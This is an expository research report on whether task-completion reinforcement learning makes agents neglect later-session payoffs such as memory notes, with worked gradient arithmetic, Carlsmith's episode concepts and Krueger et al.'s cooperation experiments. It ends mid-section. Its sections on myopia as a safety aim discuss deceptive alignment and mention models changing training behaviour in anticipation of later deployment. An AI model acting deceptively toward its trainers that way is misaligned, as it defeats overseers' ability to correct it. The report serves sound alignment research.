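# Does reinforcement learning on task completion make language models undervalue payoffs in later sessions?

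## The question and the concepts it needs

Developers of AI agents train large language models in large part by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt when it ends, and the training procedure makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers then deploy the agents on work that lasts days or months, where each run can read files and notes that earlier runs left. One worry is that the training teaches models to neglect anything that helps only in a later run.

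Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug, but the test suite still fails for an unrelated reason. After a dozen commands, the agent learns that the tests need the address of a local Redis database, which no document in the repository mentions. It supplies the address and the tests pass. It can now stop, or it can first add a line about Redis to a notes file. The line does nothing for the present task, but with it the next run could skip those dozen commands. This example is close to real use. *How Claude remembers your project*, Anthropic's documentation on memory for its coding agent Claude Code, gives a local Redis instance for the API tests as an example of something worth remembering.

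An agent may stop without writing the line because of how it was trained, but several more ordinary explanations fit the same behaviour. We need a few concepts to tell these explanations apart.

### How the training works

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language-model agent the policy is the model itself: given the task and everything so far, it assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Some of the tokens it produces form tool calls, such as a shell command or a file edit. A reward is a number that scores what happened. In coding tasks it usually depends on whether tests pass. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later ones possibly scaled down:

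return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, and T is the last step that counts. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", because only the next reward matters to it. Discounting is probably not the main issue for language-model agents. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a method for training coding agents on long tasks, sets γ to 1, so a reward at the end of the task counts in full for the first action. T matters more for the Redis note, because the sum excludes any benefit after step T, whatever the value of γ.

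Policy-gradient training lets the model act, then changes its parameters to make each action it took more or less probable, in proportion to the action's advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines advantage as how much better an action is than the average in the same situation. Methods estimate that average differently. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the mean score of a group of sampled attempts at the same task (64 per question in the original experiments). It subtracts this mean from each attempt's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the attempt as its advantage.

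Of eight attempts at the bug above, six pass the tests and score 1, and two fail and score 0, so the mean is 0.75. Before the division, each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.25. If one of the six also wrote the Redis line, training makes writing that line a little more probable because the attempt passed. But the other five passing attempts ended without a note, and training makes that more probable too. Over many groups the two effects cancel, so on average training makes writing the note neither more nor less probable.

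Now suppose all eight attempts pass, but the trainer penalizes length, so the note lowers its attempt's reward by 0.02. If the attempts are otherwise alike, the one with the note has an advantage of −0.0175 and the others have +0.0025. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about −2.6 and +0.4. A penalty of 0.0002 would give the same results after division, because dividing removes the scale. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the code-editor company Cursor, reports leaving out the division because it inflates small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct.

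Credit assignment means deciding how much of an outcome each earlier action caused, and so how strongly to reinforce it. GRPO does little of this because it gives the whole attempt one score. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, agents' training attempts run from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more. A wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it.

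### Context windows, sessions and persistent memory

A language model works only from the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) compares the window to working memory and describes a debugging assistant that has no other memory. The assistant relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that broke the build on Friday.

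A session is one run of a deployed agent, from a fresh context to its end. Persistent memory is whatever remains after a session ends and is available to the next one, such as files, notes and records. A memory write is an action that adds to or changes this memory, and a handover note is a short text that one session or agent leaves for its successor. In Claude Code, people write one set of memory files and the model writes another. Anthropic says the model decides whether to save information by judging whether it would be useful in a future conversation, and that it does not save something in every session. This report is about that judgement. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's index file, whichever comes first. The model has to open its other notes itself.

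Developers who build their own agents can get something similar from Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which gives the model commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a memory directory. An agent with a shell needs no special tool because it can write notes to a text file.

A session can also outlast one context window through compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues in a fresh window that starts from the summary. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction usually happens when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full. A compaction summary looks much like a handover note, but the two differ in which of their effects the training reward can cover.

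### Where an episode ends

In ordinary usage, an episode is the unit of practice that a trainer scores, such as a game of chess, a conversation or a bug fix. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the "intuitive episode". He distinguishes it from the "incentivized episode", the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. Consequences beyond that span don't affect the updates to the model, so training wouldn't push the model to stop ignoring them. In a training run from January to July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, and it may be far shorter.

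From here on, "episode" means what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the stretch of interaction whose reward can change the training update for the actions taken in it. Within-episode reward is computed only from what happens before the episode ends, such as tests passed. Training is myopic if it credits an action only with reward up to a fixed cut-off, such as the end of the current step or episode.

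An episode may not end where the trainer says it does. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Even if the trainer calls each day an episode, whether training pushes the agent towards giving depends on the algorithm and the rest of the training setup.

In current practice, one training episode can span several context windows. When Composer 2 fills its window during training, it summarises and carries on, and Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries. Li and colleagues likewise reward up to three summaries per attempt by whether the task succeeds. OpenAI trains in the same or a similar way; *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presented that model as the company's first natively trained to work across multiple context windows. Each summary does receive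 credit, but *RECAP* (2026) points out that this credit is noisy because a single score covers the whole attempt. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, print a summary that a research version of Composer wrote halfway through porting the game Doom. It lists the remaining faults under a heading that addresses "the next assistant". The summary has the form of a handover note, but its payoff came within the same episode.

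An episode can be shorter or longer than a session. A person may ask for five things in one session when each training episode contained only one request. A trainer could also run two sessions in a row on the same repository, score only the second, and use that score to update the model for what it did in the first. The episode would then contain both sessions, and the model would earn reward for the Redis line within the episode. Training on live use makes the boundary even less clear. In a post on such training, Cursor says its A/B tests measured whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase. If the reward includes a measure like that, the episode may extend past the end of the session.

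So the Redis line falls outside the episode only if nothing that happens after the agent stops can affect the update. Outsiders can rarely check whether this was true of a particular commercial model's training.

### Three claims

A later-session payoff is a benefit that appears only in a session after the one in which the agent acted. The hypothesis that reinforcement learning on task completion makes models undervalue such payoffs contains three claims, each stronger than the one before.

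The weakest claim, which this report calls the no-pressure claim, is that training creates no pressure towards actions with payoffs in later sessions. It follows almost directly from the definition of an episode, provided that the payoff falls outside the episode. An agent could still write excellent notes if the claim were true, because models learn from a great deal of human text, including programmers' README files, before reinforcement learning starts.

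The suppression claim is that training makes such actions rarer when they cost anything now. The write cost is the loss of expected reward in the current session caused by making a memory write. It need not be large, as the group of eight showed. Cursor subtracts a length penalty from the reward, based on a weighted combination x of several kinds of tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns:

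C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. Its slope, (1 + kx)^(−q), is the amount of reward lost for one more unit of effort, and it falls as an attempt gets longer. The same note therefore lowers the reward more after a quick fix than after hundreds of tool calls. But writing the note can also leave the reward unchanged or raise it. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and grading that favors documentation could reward the note immediately. A note that helps the agent after a compaction also brings a benefit within the same episode.

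The strongest claim concerns what the model carries into new situations. The generalisation claim is that the model comes to give later payoffs little weight even in settings unlike its training, and even when someone tells it about them. Put the choice in units of effort, say tool calls. Let c be the write cost, p the probability that a later session needs the setting, s the effort the note would then save, and h the burden that the note puts on later sessions. An agent that weighs these things writes the note when

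w × (p × s − h) > c

The factor w, the later-session weight, is how much a unit of later-session payoff counts in the model's choices relative to a unit of payoff now. If the task calls for equal weight and w is below 1, the model has a short-horizon bias. For example, with c = 1, s = 12 and h = 0, an agent with w = 1 writes the note whenever p exceeds 1/12, while an agent with w = 0.25 writes it only when p exceeds 1/3.

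Suppression does not establish that w is low. A model might learn a rule as narrow as "in this kind of repository, stop when the tests pass" and still weigh later payoffs sensibly elsewhere. Training on short episodes might even produce goals that extend far beyond them, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously.

### Other reasons for a missing note

A missing note by itself does not reveal w, because the other terms in the inequality can account for it.

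Even where the reward reaches the text, the model may be unable to write a useful note, which makes s small. Li and colleagues used GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent throughout and changed only the model that wrote the compaction summaries. Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, was 49.0 per cent with the worst summariser, 50.5 per cent when GLM-4.7-Flash summarised for itself, and 55.5 per cent with the best summariser. Those summaries were for use within one task, and a note for a stranger's later task is likely harder to get right. Experiments on handovers between sessions have also found poor notes.

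The model may not know that a later session will come. Then p is close to zero as far as the model can tell, and leaving no note is reasonable. How much information a model has about later sessions varies by product. When a developer switches on the memory tool, Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction that the context might be reset at any moment and that unrecorded progress could be lost. An agent with only a shell and a bug report gets no such warning. Even the warning is about preserving the present work, which is not quite the same as helping someone with a different task next month.

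An agent may leave out work that would help later sessions because nobody asked for it. A user who wants a bug fixed may not want a new file in the repository, and an agent that follows its instructions will leave the file out however much it values the future. In such a case the task may not call for giving later payoffs equal weight, so the omission cannot count as short-horizon bias.

Finally, the model may be right that the note is not worth writing. The next session may never touch the tests, or it may find the setting in one command. Notes also impose a continuing burden, the h in the inequality. Anthropic warns that instruction files of more than 200 lines take up context and may reduce how well the model follows them. Du adds that stale or invented memories can be worse than none, and that one bad write can contaminate a memory store for many steps.

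Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the question. Analysis of the training objective can support the no-pressure claim and show when suppression should follow. Experiments that change only where the episode ends test whether behaviour changes as the analysis predicts, though most use small artificial worlds. Training runs that reward a memory write according to a later session's score show whether models can learn to write for a successor. Handover experiments measure how much one session's notes help the next. The files that coding agents leave in real projects show what the agents do, but not why. None of this evidence gives a value for w unless the experimenter also fixes p, s, h and c and tells the model their values.

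## What the training objective rewards, and what a model may learn from it

In a hypothetical version of the Redis example, an agent that skips the note solves its current task 80 per cent of the time, and the agent in the next session solves its own task 50 per cent of the time. Writing the note lowers the success rate in the current session to 78 per cent, because it uses a turn and a little of the context window, but raises the rate in the next session to 70 per cent.

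If the trainer scores only the current session, writing the note has an advantage over not writing it of 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02. If the trainer adds up the scores of both sessions, the advantage is (0.78 + 0.70) − (0.80 + 0.50) = +0.18. The action and its consequences are the same in both cases, but the episode ends later in the second. A trainer could also count the next session at a fraction v of the current one. The advantage is then −0.02 + 0.20v, which is zero at v = 0.1 and positive above that.

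The training weight v is part of the training procedure, and the later-session weight w describes the model's choices. The generalisation claim is that a low v produces a low w. Arithmetic about v cannot establish this, but it does show when training discourages the note and how strongly.

### How training changes one decision

Imagine a model with a single decision to make, whether to write the note. Let π be the probability that it does (π is the usual symbol for a policy, not the number), and let π = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a parameter that training can change. Let c be the write cost and b the average gain in the next session's success. This b already allows for the chance that the next session never needs the note. Leaving out everything that does not depend on the note, the expected score is

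J(θ) = π(vb − c)

The derivative of the sigmoid is π(1 − π), so

dJ/dθ = π(1 − π)(vb − c)

Policy-gradient training moves θ in the direction of this derivative, on average. Since π(1 − π) is always positive, training strengthens the habit when vb > c and weakens it when vb < c.

With v = 0 and c > 0, the derivative is −π(1 − π)c, so training makes the model write less often. For a model that writes half the time, the example gives 0.25 × −0.02 = −0.005. With v = 0 and c = 0, the derivative is zero. The write rate then drifts randomly with the sampled attempts, and in a real model it can also shift when training updates other behaviour that uses the same parameters. When vb > c, training makes the model write more often. With v = 1 in the example, the derivative is 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045, which is nine times as large as with v = 0 and has the opposite sign.

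The factor π(1 − π) makes learning fastest when the model writes half the time and very slow when it almost always or almost never writes. Suppose training follows the exact gradient in steps of size 1. With v = 0, the write rate takes about 660 steps to fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and about 4,700 more to reach 1 per cent. With v = 1, it takes about 75 steps to rise from 50 to 90 per cent, but about 600 to rise from 1 to 50 per cent. So if a trainer extends the episode only after the model has almost stopped writing, there are few writes left to reinforce.

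Real training has only sampled attempts that pass or fail, so a difference of two percentage points is hard to detect. It takes about 3,300 attempts with the note and as many without for the difference to reach two standard errors. The 18-point difference over two sessions takes about 100 of each, if the two outcomes are independent. On these numbers, suppressing the note through lower task success alone would be slow and noisy.

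Many training methods also include a brake. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, in proportion to a measure of the difference between the two called the KL divergence. For the single decision above, this changes the derivative to

π(1 − π)(vb − c − β(θ − θ₀))

where θ₀ is the reference model's value of θ and β the strength of the penalty. With v = 0, suppression stops once θ has fallen by c/β. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, so a write cost of 0.02 would lower θ by 0.5 and take a model that wrote half the time down to 38 per cent. If the trainer also divides scores by a standard deviation of about 0.4, as GRPO would at this success rate, the write rate ends at about 22 per cent. The brake can move, though. In the iterative version of GRPO, the trainer replaces the reference with the current model at the start of each round, so the reductions can add up.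 Some trainers leave the penalty out altogether.

### What makes a note expensive

So far c has included only lost success on the task. Trainers also charge for effort, as Cursor does with its length penalty, and a note takes effort. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, uses a simpler rule for attempts that finish and succeed:

R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N

Here n is the number of tokens the model generated, N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. Within the allowance, the note adds no penalty. Beyond it, a 300-token note adds about 0.095α after 3,000 tokens of work and about 0.01α after 30,000. As with Cursor's penalty, the note adds the most after a quick fix, and the fix may be quick once someone has found the missing setting.

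*FrogNano* also has a rule that protects the note in some cases. It discards any group of attempts that all got the same raw task score before applying the length penalty. The rule would discard the earlier group of eight passing attempts, where a tiny penalty turned into a large negative advantage for the one attempt with a note. The penalty still counts in groups where some attempts pass and others fail.

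Turn limits can reduce the reward far more than length penalties do, but only for attempts close to the limit. In *FrogNano*, an attempt that solves the task but hits a limit on context, turns, tokens per turn or time gets 0.5 instead of 1. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), timing out or reaching the maximum number of steps reduces the reward to zero. Suppose that in one attempt out of fifty, spending a turn on the note causes the model to hit the limit instead of finishing. Under the Laguna rule, this adds 0.02 to c, which doubles it and raises the break-even training weight from 0.1 to 0.2. Under *FrogNano*'s rule, it adds 0.01.

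Reward rules can also lower c. The Laguna trainers deduct 0.1 from an attempt that ends before a minimum number of tool calls, so on a very easy task a memory write could help reach the minimum. They also apply a small penalty only to the tokens of a failed tool call, which would include a failed memory write. The sign of c can therefore change from task to task, so anyone who wants to know whether a training run suppresses notes has to check rules like these.

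### Why shared memory does not fix the credit

Under group comparison, letting the memory survive between training attempts does not make training favour notes. This holds even when an agent in one session writes a note and an agent in the next session reads it and earns more reward. The conclusion follows from the GRPO formula, as derived below, and is not an experimental result.

Suppose the store contains the Redis line and the trainer samples a group of attempts at the next session's task, all starting from that store. Let rᵢ be what attempt i would have scored without the note, and suppose the note adds the same gain g to every attempt. The group's mean rises by g too, so the advantage before division is

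(rᵢ + g) − (r̄ + g) = rᵢ − r̄

The gain has cancelled, and the standard deviation hasn't changed. With pass-or-fail scores, the gain cancels because a higher pass rate also raises the average subtracted from each score. If five of ten attempts pass without the note, each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If seven pass with it, each pass has +0.3 and each failure −0.7. The advantages sum to zero both times. Training can still teach the second agent to use the note well, since attempts that use it do better than attempts that ignore it. But the note's tokens are in the first session's attempts, and the trainer compared those only on the first session's score, where writing the note has an advantage of −0.02.

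*Supersede* (2026) describes the extreme case, a run that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on episodes of six to eight sessions in which it had to keep its notes up to date. The run stopped at step 174 of a maximum 200, after ten consecutive batches in which every attempt in every group succeeded. With no differences within a group to compare, every advantage was zero. The attempts were uniformly good for a reason other than a shared note, but the subtraction works the same way.

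Replacing the group average with some other baseline does not help, though Carlsmith raises a doubt about this in *Scheming AIs*. He considers an agent that can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. He explains that policy-gradient methods update towards actions that earn more within the episode, not towards whatever policy made the episode start well. But he is unsure what happens if the agent can't tell whether its predecessor was generous. Days that start with a gift would then bring more reward than expected, and might reinforce giving.

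A calculation settles the doubt for a plain policy gradient. Suppose the agent gives half the time, so that the average day brings 5.5 units. On a day with a gift, the agent ends up with 10 units if it gives and 11 if it takes, which are 4.5 and 5.5 above average. The update makes whichever choice the agent made more likely, but the increase is larger for taking, so the expected push on θ is 0.25 × (4.5 − 5.5) = −0.25. On a day without a gift, giving is 5.5 below average and taking is 4.5 below, and the expected push is again −0.25. The gift changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. Other algorithms can behave differently, and Krueger and colleagues got some of them to cooperate.

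To teach the model to write the note, the trainer has to compare attempts over both sessions, let each attempt carry its own memory store into the second session, and apply the combined score to the tokens from the first. One resulting problem, according to *Memory-R2* (2026), is that attempts with different stores no longer face the same situation. Credit is also harder to assign when an attempt writes many notes. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) explains that an early note may become useful only many sessions later, when a question calls for it, so for most notes the trainer has no direct sign of whether they helped. Giving every note the final score rewards irrelevant notes and penalizes good ones that share an attempt with a bad one. When several memories contain the same fact, the trainer cannot tell from a later failure which deletion caused it, according to *Learning What to Remember* (2026).

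### Does the model's weight follow the training weight?

Unlike the model above, which had one parameter for one decision, real models use the same parameters in many situations. The same updates could therefore produce a narrow rule about notes, a general neglect of the future, or almost no change.

Carlsmith, in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, gives the main argument for expecting neglect. He imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within the century. The letter may well make a solution more likely, but the model gets no reward for it, and training makes such letters rarer. By definition, the gradients put no direct pressure on the model to have goals beyond the episode, and they penalise such goals to the extent that these lead it to give up reward within the episode. These are the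 cases v = 0 and c > 0, applied to goals instead of a single action. Carlsmith adds that trainers can deliberately strengthen this penalty by offering a model a choice between gold coins in this episode and more gold coins later, and updating against it whenever it prefers the later coins.

However, the penalty applies only when the model has a chance to spend effort on a later session's benefit. A coding sandbox that is deleted after each attempt, with no notes directory and no successor, offers few such chances. Any effect on notes would have to spill over from other things the model learns, such as stopping as soon as the tests pass. That spillover is plausible, but it need not depend on when the benefit arrives. A model that has learned to skip all work the tests don't check will also leave out a warning that would help the user immediately.

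Models may care about the future anyway. As Carlsmith says, goals do not come with time limits by default, and making a model indifferent to what happens after a cut-off may take extra work. A model trained to solve a problem may still care about solving it after the five minutes are up. Carlsmith also doubts that a model would think in episodes. It might count its budget in tokens or clicks, and that limit needn't coincide with the end of the trainer's episode. For the Redis line, the next session could be a few thousand tokens away, or it could fall outside the count if the model counts from the start of its own context.

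Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, made a more specific argument in a comment under Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). He pointed out that reinforcement learning applies a discount factor between steps within an episode but has none between episodes. In the real world, where an agent's actions in one episode affect the next, the natural generalisation may be to keep discounting at the same rate past the artificial boundary. With γ = 1, as in Li and colleagues' training of coding agents, an agent that did this would give the next session full weight. With γ = 0.99 per step, it would write the note in the example if the payoff came within about 229 steps, because 0.99²²⁹ is about 0.1.

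Dai had argued in the same thread that gradient descent would train this away. A far-sighted model probably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and if looking further reduces reward in the current episode, training would keep shortening the horizon until the model ignored everything beyond that episode. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, added that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward per episode. Both replies describe what training does when it has enough opportunities to correct the model. If nothing in training carries over from one episode to the next, Hubinger's agent and a strictly episodic agent earn the same reward, so the gradient favours neither. For current coding agents, the outcome seems to depend on how often training includes choices that reduce reward in the current episode and help only in later ones,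 which outsiders don't know.

Far-sighted behaviour may also come from imitation. A language model trained on programmers' text can write the Redis line because a careful programmer would, without itself putting any weight on the next session. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues more generally that a model can ignore the effects of its own predictions and still predict people who pursue long-term goals. But imitation supplies only the starting write rate, and reinforcement learning then lowers that rate wherever writing notes reduces reward, at the pace worked out above. The starting rate may not be very high, since programmers skip a lot of documentation, which therefore never appears in the training text.

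Training on longer episodes might make a model less likely to neglect later payoffs. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained on month-long episodes would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, and that these habits might carry over to consequences beyond the month. He calls part of this intuition very hazy, and notes that the basic argument for why a model would neglect what happens after an episode applies to a month-long episode as much as to a five-minute one. But he is mostly concerned with goals on the scale of galaxies and trillions of years. A coding session next Tuesday is much closer to what a long episode covers, so a model would not have to generalise as far to take it into account.

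Pretraining provides a little evidence about how far such preparation reaches. While a transformer processes one token, it also computes things that help it predict later tokens, because the gradient from those later predictions flows back through the attention layers. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments that blocked this flow in four models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and compared them with four ordinary ones. Blocking it hardly hurt the smallest model, but the harm grew with model size. The post gives no figures and cautions against taking the results as strong evidence. The gradient reaches only to the end of the training text, so the experiments show preparation within the range that training covers but don't test for it beyond that range.

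When Cursor uses compaction during training, the model summarizes its context and the summary is rewarded by the final result. This gives the model practice at writing for a reader who has lost the context. But because the summary is triggered by a full window, the model gets much less practice at deciding whether a note is worth writing.

A trainer can also reward far-sighted action within a short episode by judging what the action is likely to lead to. Developers already do something like this when they train models to be harmless. Carlsmith observes that a lab wants its model to refuse help with a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade, although the training episode may be a single conversation. A grader could reward a useful-looking note in the same way, which would make c negative. But the model may learn to write what the grader likes. A judgement made today is also noisier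 than a result measured next month, and the grader may not be able to tell a note that helps from one that only looks helpful.

In experiments, some models have changed their behaviour during training because of what they expected to happen after it, so a model trained on limited episodes may still care about what happens once they end.

None of these arguments is conclusive, because nearly all of them depend on the mix of situations in training. Neither the gradient nor the arguments about goals establish how much of any pressure against writing notes remains when someone tells the model that a later session will read them.

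### Short horizons as a safety aim

Some alignment researchers have wanted models that ignore the future because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards. Deceiving trainers in this way means giving something up now to gain later, so a model that never makes such trades would seem to have no reason to do it.

*Open Problems with Myopia* tests this idea with a button that gives an agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. The desired agent reliably presses it, because one that holds back is trading present reward for future reward, as a deceptive agent would. In the Redis example, pressing the button corresponds to stopping without a note. The ratio of present loss to later gain is also one to ten, so an agent would write the note and leave the button alone only if its later-session weight were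 above 0.1. The disposition that would reassure a safety researcher would therefore also lead the agent to skip the note, and the developer would have to find the Redis setting again.

The post separates myopic training, which concerns which rewards reach the update, from myopic cognition, which concerns how the resulting model makes decisions. According to the post, nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. Myopic training might produce it but doesn't guarantee it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes models that don't think about the future at all, models that think about it but place no value on it, and models that choose without regard to the effects of their choices. A model can think about a future it doesn't value. For example, predicting the next chess move well requires working out the replies, even for a model that values only the next move. Similarly, training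 that gives no value to a later session doesn't necessarily remove a model's ability to foresee what that session will need.

An agent that places no value on the future may still refrain from pressing the button. In one case from *Open Problems with Myopia*, the agent reasons that its predecessor thought exactly as it does. If it holds back, its predecessor probably did too, so it gives up 1 but avoids losing 10, a net gain of 9 in the present episode. In another case, pressing takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past step 1,000. An agent might also just have the goal of not pressing the button. Similarly, a model that gives its successor no weight could still write notes for it, because it expects its predecessor to have done the same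 or because it has a habit of writing notes. Counting notes is therefore not enough to estimate w from behaviour.

Carlsmith thinks that an AI kept to short horizons for safety could often still do useful long-term work. He imagines an AI that cares only about the immediate reward for each step it proposes, helping a person who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year. If the person can recognise good next steps without being able to think of them, the AI's best way to earn reward is to propose steps that work. He also lists reasons this might not be enough. People may be unable to check the steps that matter most, or to build a system that stays short-sighted. Such a system may be easy to turn into a long-term optimiser, and rivals who train for long-term goals directly may do better.

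The same arrangement could produce good notes from an agent with w = 0. A grader would reward the note at the end of the session, so the agent would not need to care about its successor. But the grader would have to recognise which facts someone without the agent's context will need. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* identifies this as the difficulty, because it usually becomes clear whether a note is useful only when someone looks for it.

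## Experiments that vary how far the reward reaches

If the training weight v determines whether training favours investing in the future, then changing only v should change what an agent does. Researchers have tried this on agents with a single parameter and, later, on language models with several billion. Some of the single-parameter agents invested in the future even though the update rule gave later reward no weight.

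### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, wanted agents to neglect later payoffs. They were worried about systems that recommend news articles and are scored on how well they predict what users will click. Such a system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users, for instance by driving away the unpredictable ones. Changing the users raises the score only later, so a system that learns from immediate reward alone should have no incentive to do it. They built small test environments to find out which training methods keep an agent that short-sighted.

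In one of them, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting gives 1/2 more than cooperating. It also puts the agent in the upper row at the next step, where each entry is 1 lower. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Like writing the Redis line, cooperating brings a loss now and a gain later. Here the loss is 1/2 and the gain is 1, so cooperating breaks even at a training weight of 1/2.

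The agents cannot see their previous choices, and each agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained them with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and a discount factor of zero, which makes v zero. The agents learned to defect, as the earlier formula predicts. With these payoffs, the derivative for cooperating is π(1 − π)(v − 1/2), which is negative at v = 0.

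The next experiment added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many agents learned side by side, each in its own copy of the game. Every T steps, the procedure replaced the worst-scoring 20 per cent of agents with copies of agents from the best-scoring 20 per cent, and made small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned by REINFORCE with a discount of zero, and the payoffs stayed the same. Yet the agents often ended up cooperating, especially when the population was large and T was small.

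A second test gave the same result. The task was to predict two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the best score on the current step, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Learners trained the ordinary way settled on zero. Those trained with population-based training often predicted above 0.5, which worsened their current score but made the next step easier.

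### Why the agents cooperated

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms, and tested each with an algorithm that has only one of them.

One is that the outer loop may look further ahead than the inner one. To isolate this, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted the agents to maximise the sum of their rewards over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. The payoff table explains why. Over a window of T steps, an agent that always defects gains T/2 from its defections and pays 1 for each of them except the last, whose cost falls after the window closes. Its net gain over an agent that always cooperates is

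T/2 − (T − 1) = 1 − T/2

This is +1/2 for T = 1, zero for T = 2 and −4 for T = 10. The outer loop had in effect lengthened the episode, although the inner loop still credited each action with one step's reward. The last action in every window still gets no credit for its later effects, just as an agent gets no credit for leaving a note in the last session of a training episode.

That cannot explain everything, because population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it scored agents on a single step. The second mechanism matters here because an agent's policy changes little from one step to the next. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and it now receives the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Steady cooperators score 0 on any given step, and steady defectors score −1/2. An outer loop that compares them on one step therefore keeps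 the cooperators, even though each would have scored 1/2 more on that step by defecting.

In an appendix, Krueger and colleagues work through the start of an example with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector scores 1/2, the best result in the population, so the procedure copies it over another agent. At the next step, the copy scores 1/2 because it has taken over a game in which the last move was cooperation. The original defector scores −1/2, and the copy replaces it. If the example continues under the same rules, both defectors then score −1/2 while the cooperators score 0, and selection removes every defector within a few steps.

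Q-learning has this second mechanism without any outer loop. It estimates each action's reward, here as a simple average of past rewards, and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues again set the discount to zero and had the agent pick at random 10 per cent of the time. The agent's previous action determines which row of the table applies. If both rows came up equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But an agent that usually cooperates is usually in the row that follows cooperation, so its estimate for cooperating stays close to zero. When the estimate for defecting becomes higher, the agent switches, gains 1/2 once, and then loses 1/2 on every further defection until cooperating has the higher estimate again. In three of the five runs in the main text, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the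 time.

In these runs, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and fixed the starting state as cooperation. They report that without some such start, the agent always learned to defect. Even with it, only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation, though longer runs of 50,000 steps showed that cooperation could last.

The REINFORCE result is the most relevant of these to language models, because developers train them with policy-gradient methods. It matches the earlier calculation for Carlsmith's example, in which a plain policy gradient also pushed the agent away from giving. The outer loop could matter too. If a developer trained several versions of a model and kept whichever did best on work spread over many sessions, that selection could favour a version that writes notes, even if each version had earned reward only within single sessions.

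### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues used a method they call context swapping to restore short-sighted behaviour. N agents play N copies of the game, and each agent moves to the next copy after every step. When an agent cooperates, the benefit goes to the next agent to play that copy. The outer loop ranks the agents against each other, so cooperating lowers an agent's relative score.

In both small tests, this brought the undesired behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation in every run, except with a population of ten agents and an interval of one step, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent. Shared memory under GRPO likewise gives no credit to the attempt that wrote the Redis line, because every attempt in the next group inherits it.

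Context swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users return more often if they like what they see. Population-based training made twenty recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, this extra change appeared only above about 60 per cent accuracy, so only fairly capable recommenders seemed to exploit their influence on users. Swapping had little effect on accuracy or on these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the audiences grow apart over time, so a recommender moved to a new audience has been trained for different users.

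Coding agents would have the same problem if a trainer moved them between repositories mid-project. Giving each attempt a fresh sandbox avoids this, but then no agent can benefit from notes left in an earlier attempt.

### Language models that try again

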